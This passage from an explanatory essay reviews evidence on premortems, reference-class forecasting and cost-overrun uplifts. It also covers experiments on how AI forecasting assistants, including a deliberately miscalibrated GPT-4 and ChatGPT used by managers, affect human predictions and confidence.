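Collins, in *The premortem*, checked this claim against the study and found that it measured something else. Mitchell and her colleagues varied whether people treated an event as certain or only possible, and whether they looked back on it or ahead to it. People who imagined that the event had happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the study can't show that people identified more correct reasons. If a founder lists thirteen reasons for failure instead of ten, the extra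 three may all be far-fetched.

The figure has changed further as people have repeated it. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* says that people who imagine an event has already occurred have a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes, which is worse than random guessing on a question with two possible answers.

### Confidence in a plan

*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) compared the premortem with other ways of reviewing a plan. In the study, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. The five conditions included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, and an open critique. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. The students then thought of solutions,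 and confidence rose again, most in the premortem group.

Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show which level of confidence was right. The fall in confidence was an improvement only if the students started out overconfident. Their solutions would also have had to work to justify the later rise, and people can feel better about a plan after writing down solutions they never carry out.

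Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, tested whether imagining any outcome has the same effect as imagining failure. They asked 53 students to imagine an email from their university giving them five days to change their password after a possible security breach. Some students then imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than the other two groups, which did not differ clearly from each other.

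In a second experiment, with 43 students, people who did a premortem alone lost about as much confidence as people who did one in a group. A founder without a team can therefore probably get the same effect by herself. But the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference, and it did not compare how many useful risks people found alone and in groups. Colleagues should help most with finding those risks.

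Lower confidence can make forecasts worse. Suppose two founders both have real orders and a 46% chance of success, like the founder in the earlier example. One puts her chance at 70% and the other at 40%. A premortem lowers both estimates by 20 percentage points:

| | Before | After | Squared gap from 46%, before | Squared gap from 46%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First founder | 70% | 50% | 0.058 | 0.002 |
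| Second founder | 40% | 20% | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Average | 55% | 35% | 0.031 | 0.035 |

The premortem helps the first founder, but the two forecasts together are slightly less accurate than before. These ventures break even at a one-in-three chance of success, so the first founder still goes ahead, while the second drops a venture worth about $38,000 on average. Founders like the second are common, at least in France, where Hebert found that more founders were too pessimistic than too optimistic.

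A list of reasons for failure is also weak evidence that a venture will fail, because almost any venture could fail for many reasons. By Bayes' rule, the list should lower a founder's forecast only if lists for ventures that later fail tend to be longer or more worrying than lists for ventures that succeed. None of these experiments tested for that difference.

### Better plans and fewer errors

A premortem that improves a plan can be useful even if it doesn't make forecasts more accurate. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff tested this in 2016 by randomly assigning 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six and training each team in either premortems or ordinary brainstorming. The teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to give a torpedo a proximity fuse, which sets off the explosive near the target rather than on contact, and to recommend changes.

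Senior faculty members scored the results. They counted a risk as good if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility, and a change to the plan as good if it scored above 70 for both creativity and usefulness. Collins reports that the premortem teams found more good risks and proposed better changes. The researchers had based the plan on a real project whose managers had missed some serious risks, and the premortem teams were also better at finding those.

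This is better evidence for Klein's claim than the 1989 study, because some of the risks had really occurred. But it comes from one historical case and only about 20 teams. The scoring also favored unusual risks, so a likely one, such as running out of money, would earn few points for creativity.

Real premortems may favor unusual risks as well. McDermott (2023) took part in one of Klein's premortems as a new graduate and remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful. Someone under that pressure may skip an obvious cause and offer a clever one. Klein has since added a step for ranking the causes, which ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems* calls "Racking & Stacking".

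*Premortem light* (2016) measured how well people carried out their plans. In the experiment, 48 student cadets in an officer training program at Michigan Technological University worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team did a short premortem before half of the challenges and reviewed its plan in its usual way before the other half. With the premortem, teams made better plans and fewer errors, were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and took no longer overall.

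This is the most encouraging result on outcomes other than stated confidence. But the cadets had to attempt every challenge, so the experiment could not show whether a premortem makes people give up on things worth doing. They also found out within minutes whether a plan worked, which can take a founder years.

Evidence from working organizations is favorable but weaker. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River nuclear site. It credited the technique with greatly improving teams' ability to identify risks. The review was not an experiment, so it can't show how those projects would have gone without premortems.

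### Blaming outside causes

When people imagine their own failure, they may choose explanations that excuse them from blame. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer tested this in four studies with 2,345 participants (*Problems with Premortems*, Academy of Management conference proceedings, 2022). Three were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans in advance, and the fourth was a small pilot.

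| Task | Participants | Paid for results |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting basketball playoffs | 937 | Yes |
| Predicting fantasy football | 708 | Yes |
| Achieving a health goal | 615 | No |
| Solving anagrams (pilot) | 85 | Yes |

Participants made a prediction or set a goal. Depending on the study and their group, they then imagined doing badly, imagined doing well, thought about the outcome without imagining it as good or bad, or did no exercise. Those who did an exercise listed at least two reasons for the outcome. Participants could then act to improve their results, for example by doing more research or changing their prediction. They also reported how well they expected to do.

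The premortem lowered confidence, most clearly when compared with imagining success. If imagining success raises confidence, that comparison exaggerates the premortem's effect, so the comparison with no exercise is a better guide for deciding whether to do a premortem.

People who imagined failure also gave more reasons outside their control, such as weather or bad luck. Gandhi and colleagues call this a self-serving bias, similar to the Utah business owners' misattribution but about future outcomes. Some of these reasons may have been accurate, since people predicting a basketball game don't control the score. But if people blame luck for failure and credit their own skill for success on the same task, at least one explanation is probably biased.

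This matters for a founder because she can do less about outside causes. If she writes "I hired too early", she can delay hiring, but if she writes "a recession", she can only prepare for one. In a premortem, an assistant could therefore ask her for at least two causes within her control.

Participants who did the premortem were no more or less likely than the others to act to improve their results. The studies thus give no sign that a premortem discourages effort or that lower confidence made people prepare better. Participants in these tasks could not abandon a business or lose their savings, and extra work could do little to improve a sports prediction.

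### Plans with too little risk

A premortem can also make a team too cautious. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who recommend premortems for national security strategy, warn that participants may use one to water down a plan, or may prolong the exercise in a futile effort to minimize every risk. They add that a plan with very low risk may have little or no upside.

Suppose the founder with a 46% chance of turning $100,000 into $300,000 does a premortem and decides to open a small kiosk instead. The kiosk costs $30,000 and has a 70% chance of bringing in $45,000. Her chance of failure falls from 54% to 30%, but her expected gain falls from $38,000 to:

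0.7 × $45,000 − $30,000 = $1,500

She may still prefer the kiosk if losing $100,000 would ruin her. Otherwise, she has given up nearly all of the venture's value to make it safer. Someone who only counted failed businesses would see this as an improvement.

Klein now teaches a variation, which ShadowBox Training calls the "Double-Barreled" approach, meant to balance the risks of a plan against those of doing nothing. A founder could apply it by imagining a second failure, in which she never opened the business and a competitor did well with the same idea.

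### What an AI assistant could add

An AI assistant can't tell a founder what a quiet colleague knows about her landlord, but it can suggest causes of failure from other businesses. This matters because people overlook many of the things that are important to them. *A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) describes an experiment in which business students listed their objectives in choosing a summer internship. When they later saw a longer list compiled from other people's answers, they ticked 15 objectives on average, but had come up with only about half of those on their own.

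People also fail to allow for what a list leaves out. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a study in which hospitality managers judged the probabilities of different causes of a problem. When the researchers removed six of twelve causes from the list, the managers should have moved the probability of those six to the category "all other", but they moved very little of it.

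This result also suggests that a founder may give too much weight to the causes of failure she sees on her screen, if she gives hardly any to those she can't see. A team runs out of reasons after a few rounds, but an AI assistant can easily produce fifty. If she lowers her forecast a little for each one, she could talk herself out of any venture.

The order in which the founder and the assistant list causes of failure also matters. Soll, Milkman and Payne explain that people who fixate on one type of solution tend to produce variations on it. A founder who reads the assistant's list first may think only of similar causes and leave out the ones she alone knows about.

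Researchers have tested AI tools that use related methods. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people predicted something about a person from a profile, with help from an AI. Before stating their confidence, some had to name the features of the profile that favored a different prediction, and the most likely reason if they turned out to be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had people question the assumptions behind an AI's plan for a writing task. One step in the plan was to find the issues that customer reviews mentioned most often, which assumes that customers mention important issues more often. *What Does Success Look Like?* (2025) used AI to help people think ahead about their meetings.

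None of these is a premortem. No published experiment appears to have had an AI assistant run a premortem with a person and then measured the person's decision.

### A second shop

A baker with one profitable shop wants to open another. She expects the new shop to sell $30,000 worth of bread and cakes a month, of which ingredients take 40%. Rent and staff cost $12,000 a month. Fitting out the shop costs $90,000, or $1,500 a month over a five-year lease. Her expected profit is:

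0.6 × $30,000 − $12,000 − $1,500 = $4,500 a month

The assistant saves this forecast. It then asks her to imagine that two years have passed and she has closed the new shop at a loss, and to write down why. It makes no suggestions yet. She writes that too few people walked past, there was a recession, and the oven kept breaking down.

Only now does the assistant add causes she has missed. One is that the first shop did worse once she was no longer there every day. Another is that the new shop took customers from the old one. It asks her to cross out any that don't apply. She crosses out the lost customers, because the shops are on opposite sides of the city, and the oven, because it is new and under warranty. Each remaining cause gets a test or a change of plan:

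| Cause | Who thought of it | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| The first shop does worse without her | Assistant | Test: stays away for two weeks and compares sales |
| Too few people walk past | Baker | Test: counts passers-by outside both shops for a week |
| A recession | Baker | Change of plan: asks for the right to end the lease after two years |

She first stays away from the old shop, and its sales fall by 10%. She decides to promote an employee to manager, which costs another $1,200 a month. The new shop now needs monthly sales of $24,500 to break even, which is 18% less than she forecast. Her forecast assumed that the new street was as busy as the old one, so before she starts counting passers-by, she writes down that she will drop the plan if the new street has more than 18% fewer than the old one.

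The new street turns out to have 10% fewer. If sales fall in proportion, they will be $27,000 a month, and only now does she revise her forecast:

0.6 × $27,000 − $12,000 − $1,500 − $1,200 = $1,500 a month

The new shop still looks worthwhile, but it should earn only a third of what she first expected. Because the margin is thin and a week's count is only a rough guide to a year's sales, she might first rent a market stall on the street for a few weekends.

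If she had revised the forecast as soon as she finished the list, she would have based the change only on her own unease. Cutting expected sales by 30%, to $21,000, would have changed the forecast to a loss of $900 a month, and she would have dropped the plan without counting anyone.

Klein adds that a premortem makes people more alert to early signs of trouble. The assistant can help by saving the list of causes and asking about each one every month after the shop opens. If sales are disappointing, the baker can check which causes occurred, which makes it harder to blame something that didn't happen, such as a recession.

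## Base rates and reference-class forecasting

The baker revised her forecast by studying her own plan, but she could also have asked how second bakeries usually do. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) calls forecasting from the details of one's own plan the inside view, and forecasting from how comparable cases went the outside view.

Kahneman saw the difference in 1976, when he was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. He asked everyone how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated their team as slightly below average, although his own estimate had been much like everyone else's. The team finished about eight years later, and according to Collins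 in *The outside view*, nobody ever used the textbook.

In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy of the expert's figures a fluke that should not count as evidence for the outside view. The team had heard a much better forecast, but Kahneman and Lovallo report that nobody was willing to conclude that the project should stop, so the team dropped the subject and carried on as before.

Inside-view forecasts tend to be too optimistic because a plan can fail in many ways. If ten independent things must go right and each has a 95% chance, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. A premortem can identify more causes of failure, but the record of past projects also reflects causes nobody would have thought of.

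Detailed planning may even make forecasts worse. Cassar (2010), in *Are Individuals Entering Self-Employment Overly Optimistic?*, studied Americans who were trying to start businesses. They overestimated their chance of getting a business running, and those who succeeded had overestimated its sales. People who had prepared financial projections were more overoptimistic about sales than people who had not. Cassar attributes this to the inside view, in which founders focus on their own plans rather than on other people's results. But the projections were not randomly assigned, so founders with high hopes may have been more likely to prepare them, and some founders may have prepared them to impress a bank.

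### Correcting an intuitive forecast

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, proposed a way to combine the two views, which Lovallo and Kahneman recommended to managers in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2003. A café owner forecasting next year's revenue growth would go through five steps:

1. Choose a reference class, such as cafés of the same age in the same region.
2. Find the distribution of results. Suppose growth averaged 10%, and nine cafés in ten fell between −50% and 70%.
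3. Make an intuitive forecast. From what she knows about her own café, the owner expects 60%.
4. Judge how well such forecasts predict. The measure is *r*, the correlation between forecasts and results, which is 0 if forecasts are useless and 1 if they are perfect. She puts it at 0.3.
5. Correct the intuitive forecast toward the class average.

forecast = class average + *r* × (intuition − class average)

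= 10% + 0.3 × (60% − 10%) = 25%

With an *r* of 0 she should forecast 10% whatever her impressions, and with an *r* of 1 she should keep her 60%.

The hard part is estimating *r*, ideally from a record of her past forecasts. Without one, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often she could tell which of two cafés would grow faster. If she would be right 65% of the time, doubling that and subtracting 100% gives 30%, or an *r* of 0.3. They call this a crude approximation, and it corrects her forecast too much. If forecasts and growth both follow a bell curve, being right about 65% of pairs implies a correlation of about 0.45, which would make her forecast 33%.

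People can also easily apply *r* backwards. In the example Collins quotes from the 2003 article, a film executive expects ticket sales of $95 million, similar films average $40 million, and *r* is 0.6. The calculation moves the forecast 60% of the way to the average, to $62 million. The 1977 formula moves it only 40% of the way, to $73 million. If the executive's forecasts were perfect, *r* would be 1, and the reversed version would replace the forecast with the average.

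Kahneman and Tversky also give a correction for overprecision. The range for one case should be narrower than the range for its class by a factor of √(1 − *r*²), which is 0.95 when *r* is 0.3. The café owner's 90% range is therefore almost as wide as the one for all cafés, running from about −32% to 82%. On a bell curve she still has about one chance in six of growing by 60% or more, nearly twice the chance of a typical café. An adviser who told her only that her forecast had fallen from 60% to 25% would make her prospects sound worse than they are. (Real businesses' results are more lopsided than a bell curve, so it is better to use the actual distribution where one exists.)

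The formula can leave some optimism in place, because it assumes that intuitive forecasts are right on average and merely too extreme. Suppose café owners typically expect 40% growth when the average is 10%. An owner who expects 60% is then only 20 points more hopeful than usual. If owners' forecasts vary about as much as their results, her forecast should be:

10% + 0.3 × (60% − 40%) = 16%

To make this correction, an adviser needs to know both what comparable founders forecast and what they achieved. Kahneman and Tversky suggested the procedure and noted that nobody had evaluated it systematically.

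### Cost overruns and official uplifts

Most of the later evidence comes from construction, where governments keep records of forecasts and results. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) cites Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, who found average cost overruns of 45% for rail projects, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. If overruns are this regular, a planner can add the usual overrun to the estimate.

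The British government began requiring such additions, which it calls optimism bias uplifts, in 2003. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, explain how they worked for transport. A funder willing to accept an even chance of going over budget added 15% to the estimated cost of a road or 40% to that of a railway. To cut the chance to 20%, the funder added 32% for a road or 57% for a railway.

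Reference-class forecasting was first used in 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The line's promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism. A reference class of 46 rail projects implied that the budget should be £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance.

The planners of Edinburgh's tram started with a reference-class forecast but replaced it with an allowance based largely on expert judgment. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, describe how the planners classified the tram as a standard civil engineering project, a class whose data came from three road projects. That gave a starting uplift of 44%. The planners cut it to 24%, arguing that they were managing the risks well, and later dropped it for a 15% risk allowance, which they believed gave them a 90%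 chance of staying within budget. The tram cost 52% more than planned, after adjusting for inflation. Flyvbjerg helped devise the uplifts, so he is not a neutral judge, but the planners' choices are on record.

Some planners may know that their figures are too low. Flyvbjerg (2013), replying to Lovallo and Kahneman in *Delusions of Success*, argues that they underrate how often people deliberately "cook" forecasts to get ventures started. Base rates can protect an investor from a founder who does this, but they can't correct the founder's beliefs, because the founder already knows the forecast is wrong.

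In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) tried to measure the effect of the British rule. Before the rule, large public projects had gone over budget by 38% on average. Among 39 large transport projects approved afterwards, the average overrun was 5%, and 62% stayed within budget, against a target of 50%. Park also looked at 68 American projects planned without reference classes. Their budgets were supposed to be sufficient 70% of the time, but only 53% of the projects stayed within them.

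These comparisons have several weaknesses. The figure of 38% comes from an earlier study that was not limited to transport, and Park could include only completed projects. Park also measured overruns against budgets that already contained the uplift. A project estimated at £100 million that costs £138 million is 38% over budget. If the government adds 32% to the estimate, the same project is less than 5% over budget, even though it costs the same. It may even cost more, since managers with a bigger budget have more to spend.

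More realistic budgets are still useful, but they did not make individual forecasts precise. The British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, and their results varied more than those of the American projects. An uplift corrects the error that projects in a class share, but not the errors specific to each project. Lowering every Stripe owner's forecast by the same amount would have had the same limitation.

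Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found that the method usually made cost forecasts more accurate. It helped less where forecasts were already good, as they were for roads in Iceland. In one of the reviewed studies, Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan examined 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank had financed. They found that reference-class forecasts would have blocked some projects that lost money, but also some that were worth building. Overall, the method would not have improved the portfolio's economic performance.

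A uniform uplift can easily lead planners to reject a worthwhile project. Cantarelli and colleagues cite an average cost overrun of 96% for dams. Suppose engineers estimate that a dam will cost $100 million and bring benefits of $150 million. Adding 96% to the cost turns the expected gain into a loss of $46 million. If this dam has simpler geology than most and goes only 20% over, rejecting it gives up a gain of $30 million. The planner needs evidence that this dam differs from the others, but should not treat good intentions as evidence, as Edinburgh did.

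### Training people to use base rates

The best experimental evidence on teaching people to use reference classes comes from forecasting tournaments on world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) describes training that warned volunteers about common biases, encouraged them to look for reference classes, and taught them to average several estimates when they had them. For example, a trained forecaster asked whether a president would leave office within the year might start with how often leaders in similar positions had done so.

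Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, compared trained and untrained forecasters over four years. The training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. An untrained forecaster's score of 0.20 would improve to between 0.178 and 0.188. The gain was small, but it appeared in every year.

The training taught several skills at once, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from base rates. Satopää and colleagues attributed most of the gain to less noise in the forecasts. The forecasters also had no stake in most of the events, whereas a founder forecasting her own sales wants a particular answer. The practice forecasts that failed to help the Stripe owners did not include results from comparable firms.

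### Which class to use

Every venture belongs to many reference classes. Suppose a woman is about to open her first business, a franchised café in her home city. If 55% of franchised cafés, 35% of cafés in her city and 20% of first businesses in catering succeed, each figure is a correct base rate for her. If she needs a one in three chance of success to break even, as in the earlier example, the first two rates are high enough to justify opening the café, but the third is not. The main objection to the outside view is that she can pick the class that suits her and call the result objective. An AI assistant prompted to start from base rates also has to choose a class.

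Kahneman and Tversky recognized that choosing a reference class can be difficult. A publisher forecasting a book's sales could compare the book with the author's other books, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. A broader class has more cases, but they tend to be less similar to the book in question. The obvious class also isn't always the right one. Lovallo and Kahneman suggest that a chemical company building a plant with a new technology may learn more from other plants with new technologies than from plants that make the same product.

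The café owner could average the three rates, which gives 37%. Averaging makes it harder for her to rely on one flattering class, and it usually reduces error. If her true chance is 46%, the three rates have an average squared error of 0.029, while their average has a squared error of 0.009. The squared error of the average can never be larger than the average of the squared errors.

Averaging the success rates of several reference classes can understate the chances of people with several separate advantages, including some of the ablest founders. Suppose 30% of all ventures succeed, and the rate is 46% both for those with signed orders and for those with experienced founders. Averaging the two higher rates gives 46% for a founder with both advantages. But if the advantages are independent pieces of evidence, each doubles her odds of success, and her chance is about 63%.

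When a narrow class has few cases, she can combine it with a broad one. Say three of the five vegan cafés in her city succeeded, compared with 30% of all cafés. If she gives the broad rate the weight of 20 cases, her estimate is:

(3 + 0.3 × 20) ÷ (5 + 20) = 36%

The weight of 20 is a judgment, and it should be smaller if vegan cafés tend to do very differently from other cafés. Cantarelli and colleagues describe simulations by Bordley in which similarly combining a reference class with a model of the particular case produced a lower error than using either alone.

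Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer proposed giving more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new one. This uses more of the information, but a hopeful founder may decide that the successful cafés are the ones most like hers. She could guard against this by having someone rate the similarities without knowing how each café turned out. She should also choose her reference classes before looking up their success rates.

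### Whether base rates change what founders do

No published trial appears to have given base rates to randomly chosen founders and then tracked whether they opened or invested in real businesses. The closest is the Colombian game, in which learning the average success rate did not noticeably deter better-prepared or worse-prepared players. Only a few dollars were at stake, so the result is weak evidence of how a founder would react with her savings at risk.

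The correction formula suggests why a base rate alone might do so little. The base rate tells a founder the class average, but she can accept that most ventures fail and still believe that hers is exceptional and that she can judge it reliably. To change her forecast, an adviser would also have to show her how poorly other founders' confidence has predicted their results.

Stories can also lead people to give less weight to statistics. Collins describes an experiment by Freymuth and Ronan in which people chose between treatments for an invented disease. When a treatment with a 90% success rate came with a story about a patient it had helped, 90% of people chose it, but only 39% did when the story was about a patient it had failed to help. A founder who has just read about a café that became a national chain may give as little weight to the failure rate.

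If a base rate persuades people, it could make them too cautious. Kahneman and Lovallo argue that managers make overly optimistic forecasts but are also too afraid of risk, because they consider each project by itself. The two errors can offset each other, so correcting only the forecast may lead a manager to reject good projects.

Suppose a company can back 20 independent ventures, each costing $100,000 with a 46% chance of paying $300,000. A manager who considers only one of them may turn it down because it will probably fail. But if the company backs all 20, it gains $760,000 on average and has only about an 11% chance of losing money overall. An adviser who corrects her forecast of success from 70% to 46% should also show her this calculation, though it is less reassuring for a founder with a single venture.

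## AI forecasting assistants

A founder who doesn't know how comparable businesses have done can get a base rate, an argument and a forecast from an AI assistant within seconds. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether such an assistant makes people's forecasts more accurate, and whether any improvement depends on the quality of its advice.

### A careful assistant and a flawed one

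In November 2023, the researchers recruited 1,152 people online and asked them to forecast six numbers about five weeks ahead, such as the dollar's value in rubles and the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean. Participants earned $5, and three people chosen at random from the ten most accurate won another $100. The analysis covers the 991 who passed an attention check and used their assistant at least once.

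Each participant got one of three assistants at random. The careful assistant was GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, instructed to act as a superforecaster, one of the unusually accurate people identified in forecasting tournaments. It was told to start from reference classes and base rates, adjust for the details of the case, weigh the arguments on each side and give a range. The flawed assistant was the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

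The six numbers had very different sizes, so Schoenegger and colleagues put the errors on a common scale:

error score = |forecast − true value| ÷ standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question

The average error score was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the careful assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the flawed one (28% lower). The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant. The researchers also asked both assistants for forecasts without a participant involved.

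| Question | Careful assistant's own forecast | Flawed assistant's own forecast | Error score: control | Error score: careful | Error score: flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants crossing the Mediterranean | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
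| Commercial flights worldwide | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in a month | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Rubles per dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

A question about the hash rate, a measure of the bitcoin network's computing power, distorted the averages. The median forecast was about 100,000 times higher among people with the flawed assistant than among the others. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that many of these others confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin, which is a far smaller number. Without this question, errors were 41% smaller with the careful assistant and 29% smaller with the flawed one, a significant difference. But the researchers decided to exclude the question after seeing the results, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison.

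### Why bad advice helped

Schoenegger and colleagues think people benefited from discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model, even one given bad instructions. The conversation may have made them think harder about their forecasts.

Another possible reason is that most people have little idea how many commercial flights there are in a day, so even a poor estimate can help. If someone guesses 40% too low and the assistant's figure is 46% too high, the average of the two is only 3% too high. Even when the two errors are unrelated, averaging helps more often than one might expect:

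average squared error of the combined forecast = (person's + assistant's) ÷ 4

This is smaller than the person's own average squared error whenever the assistant's average squared error is less than three times the person's. An assistant can therefore be much less accurate than the person using it and still improve that person's forecasts.

Base rates can't explain most of the improvement. Excluding the hash rate question, the average error score was 0.67 in the control group, 0.47 with the flawed assistant and 0.40 with the careful one. The flawed assistant was instructed to neglect base rates, yet it reduced error about three quarters as much as the careful one. The remaining quarter could have come from base rates or from another difference between the two sets of instructions, such as the flawed assistant's overconfidence.

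The flawed assistant did not help everyone, though. Again excluding the hash rate, the researchers gave the median forecasts an error score of 0.28 with the flawed assistant, compared with 0.15 in the control group and 0.11 with the careful assistant. With the hash rate included, the flawed assistant had the best median score of the three. It may have prevented some wild guesses while making sensible ones worse. A founder forecasting her own sales knows much more about them than these participants knew about migration, so bad advice is more likely to harm her forecast.

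The experiment also had no group without an assistant, so we can't tell whether people would have done just as well alone, though Schoenegger and colleagues think it unlikely that the assistants did harm overall. The control group's model was both weaker and gave no forecasts, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Participants gave single numbers about events they had no stake in, so the results don't show whether the assistants made anyone less overprecise or less hopeful about their own prospects.

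### AI forecasters in late 2026

GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model. Its training data ended in April 2023, and it could not search the internet in this experiment. Schoenegger and Park had earlier found that the original GPT-4 did no better in a forecasting tournament than someone who gave every event a 50% chance.

Since then, AI forecasters have roughly caught up with the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its earlier report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, according to its report *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the difference between superforecasters and several AI systems was no longer statistically significant. AI systems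 had already matched superforecasters in May on questions about data series such as share prices and economic statistics, which involve looking up past figures and working out base rates. Forecasting sales is a similar task, if the assistant can see the sales records.

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute uses statistics to extend the comparison to newer questions. Good Judgment, the company that organizes superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that steadily improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed measure of human ability. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that its method becomes less reliable over time.

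The forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The choice of bot also matters, since a team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points per question below the professionals.

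The leading systems are mostly specialized forecasting tools. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander estimates that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. He also says it is still unclear how well AI makes conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens first. Many of a founder's questions are conditional. The baker planning a second shop wants to know how much she would sell if she opened it. If she never opens it, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right.

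### Managers who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia

An assistant can also make people more optimistic. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment with about 300 managers and executives, and *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) gives the details. Participants saw a chart of the chip company Nvidia's recent share price, which had risen steeply, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some participants to discuss the share in small groups and others to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterward, everyone made a second forecast.

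| | After consulting ChatGPT | After talking to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | Up $5.11 | Down $2.20 |
| Forecasts with decimals, the measure of overconfidence | More common | Less common |
| Accuracy a month later | Worse than before | Better than before |

The change in optimism is the most convincing result, because the researchers assigned the managers at random and the two groups had started with similar forecasts. ChatGPT may have extrapolated from the price's earlier rise. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found this error in AI models' short-term forecasts of returns, which extended past trends even though individual shares' returns tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic on average, and their ranges were too narrow.

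The managers who talked to each other may have become more cautious because nobody wanted to look naive. They could also disagree with each other's hopeful forecasts, while a manager using ChatGPT alone had to think of objections or ask for them.

The evidence on overconfidence is weaker. A manager who writes $142.37 instead of $142 may be too sure of her forecast, but she may also have copied the figure from ChatGPT or put more effort into her answer. In the Stripe trials, owners who could win more for accuracy rounded their forecasts less. Asking managers for a range and checking how often it contained the true price would have been a better test.

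The result on accuracy depends on what one share did over a month. Suppose both groups had started with an average forecast of $140. After the consultations, the ChatGPT group's average would have been $145.11 and the other group's $137.80. If the price had then ended above $141.46, the ChatGPT group's average would have been closer. Recruiting more managers would not remove this luck, because they would all be forecasting the same share. Researchers would need to test many shares, including some that had been falling, to find out whether ChatGPT usually makes such forecasts worse.

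The version of ChatGPT in the experiment also had no current market data. Newer models can search for it, but they still make mistakes. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) tested four AI systems and found that their recommendations contained faulty financial reasoning and outdated or invented information. With guidance and supervision, the systems could outperform the market.

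Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend consulting an AI and then discussing its answer with other people. That seems sensible, but none of the managers in the experiment did both.

### Whether assistants know how sure to be

A founder who relies on an assistant's forecast also relies on its stated confidence in that forecast. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave five AI models newly generated yes-or-no questions that required reasoning, and asked them how likely each of their answers was to be correct. All five overestimated their accuracy, by between 20% and 60%. People who answered questions from the same set were right 66% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time.

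When OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 stated complete certainty, they were right about 80 to 86% of the time. Their accuracy fell by about 25 points for each 10-point drop in stated confidence, so answers they gave with 90% confidence were right only about 55 to 61% of the time.

In a second experiment, people answered a question, stated their confidence, and could then revise both. Before revising, some saw a model's answer, and others saw both its answer and its stated confidence. Seeing an answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but raised their confidence even more. Their overconfidence, which had been about 4 points, rose by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. Showing the model's confidence did not make people significantly more accurate.

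Nearly all of these changes occurred among people who were unsure of their first answer. Those who started out more confident became neither more accurate nor less overconfident. If founders respond the same way, an assistant will have little effect on the most confident founders and will make unsure founders too confident.

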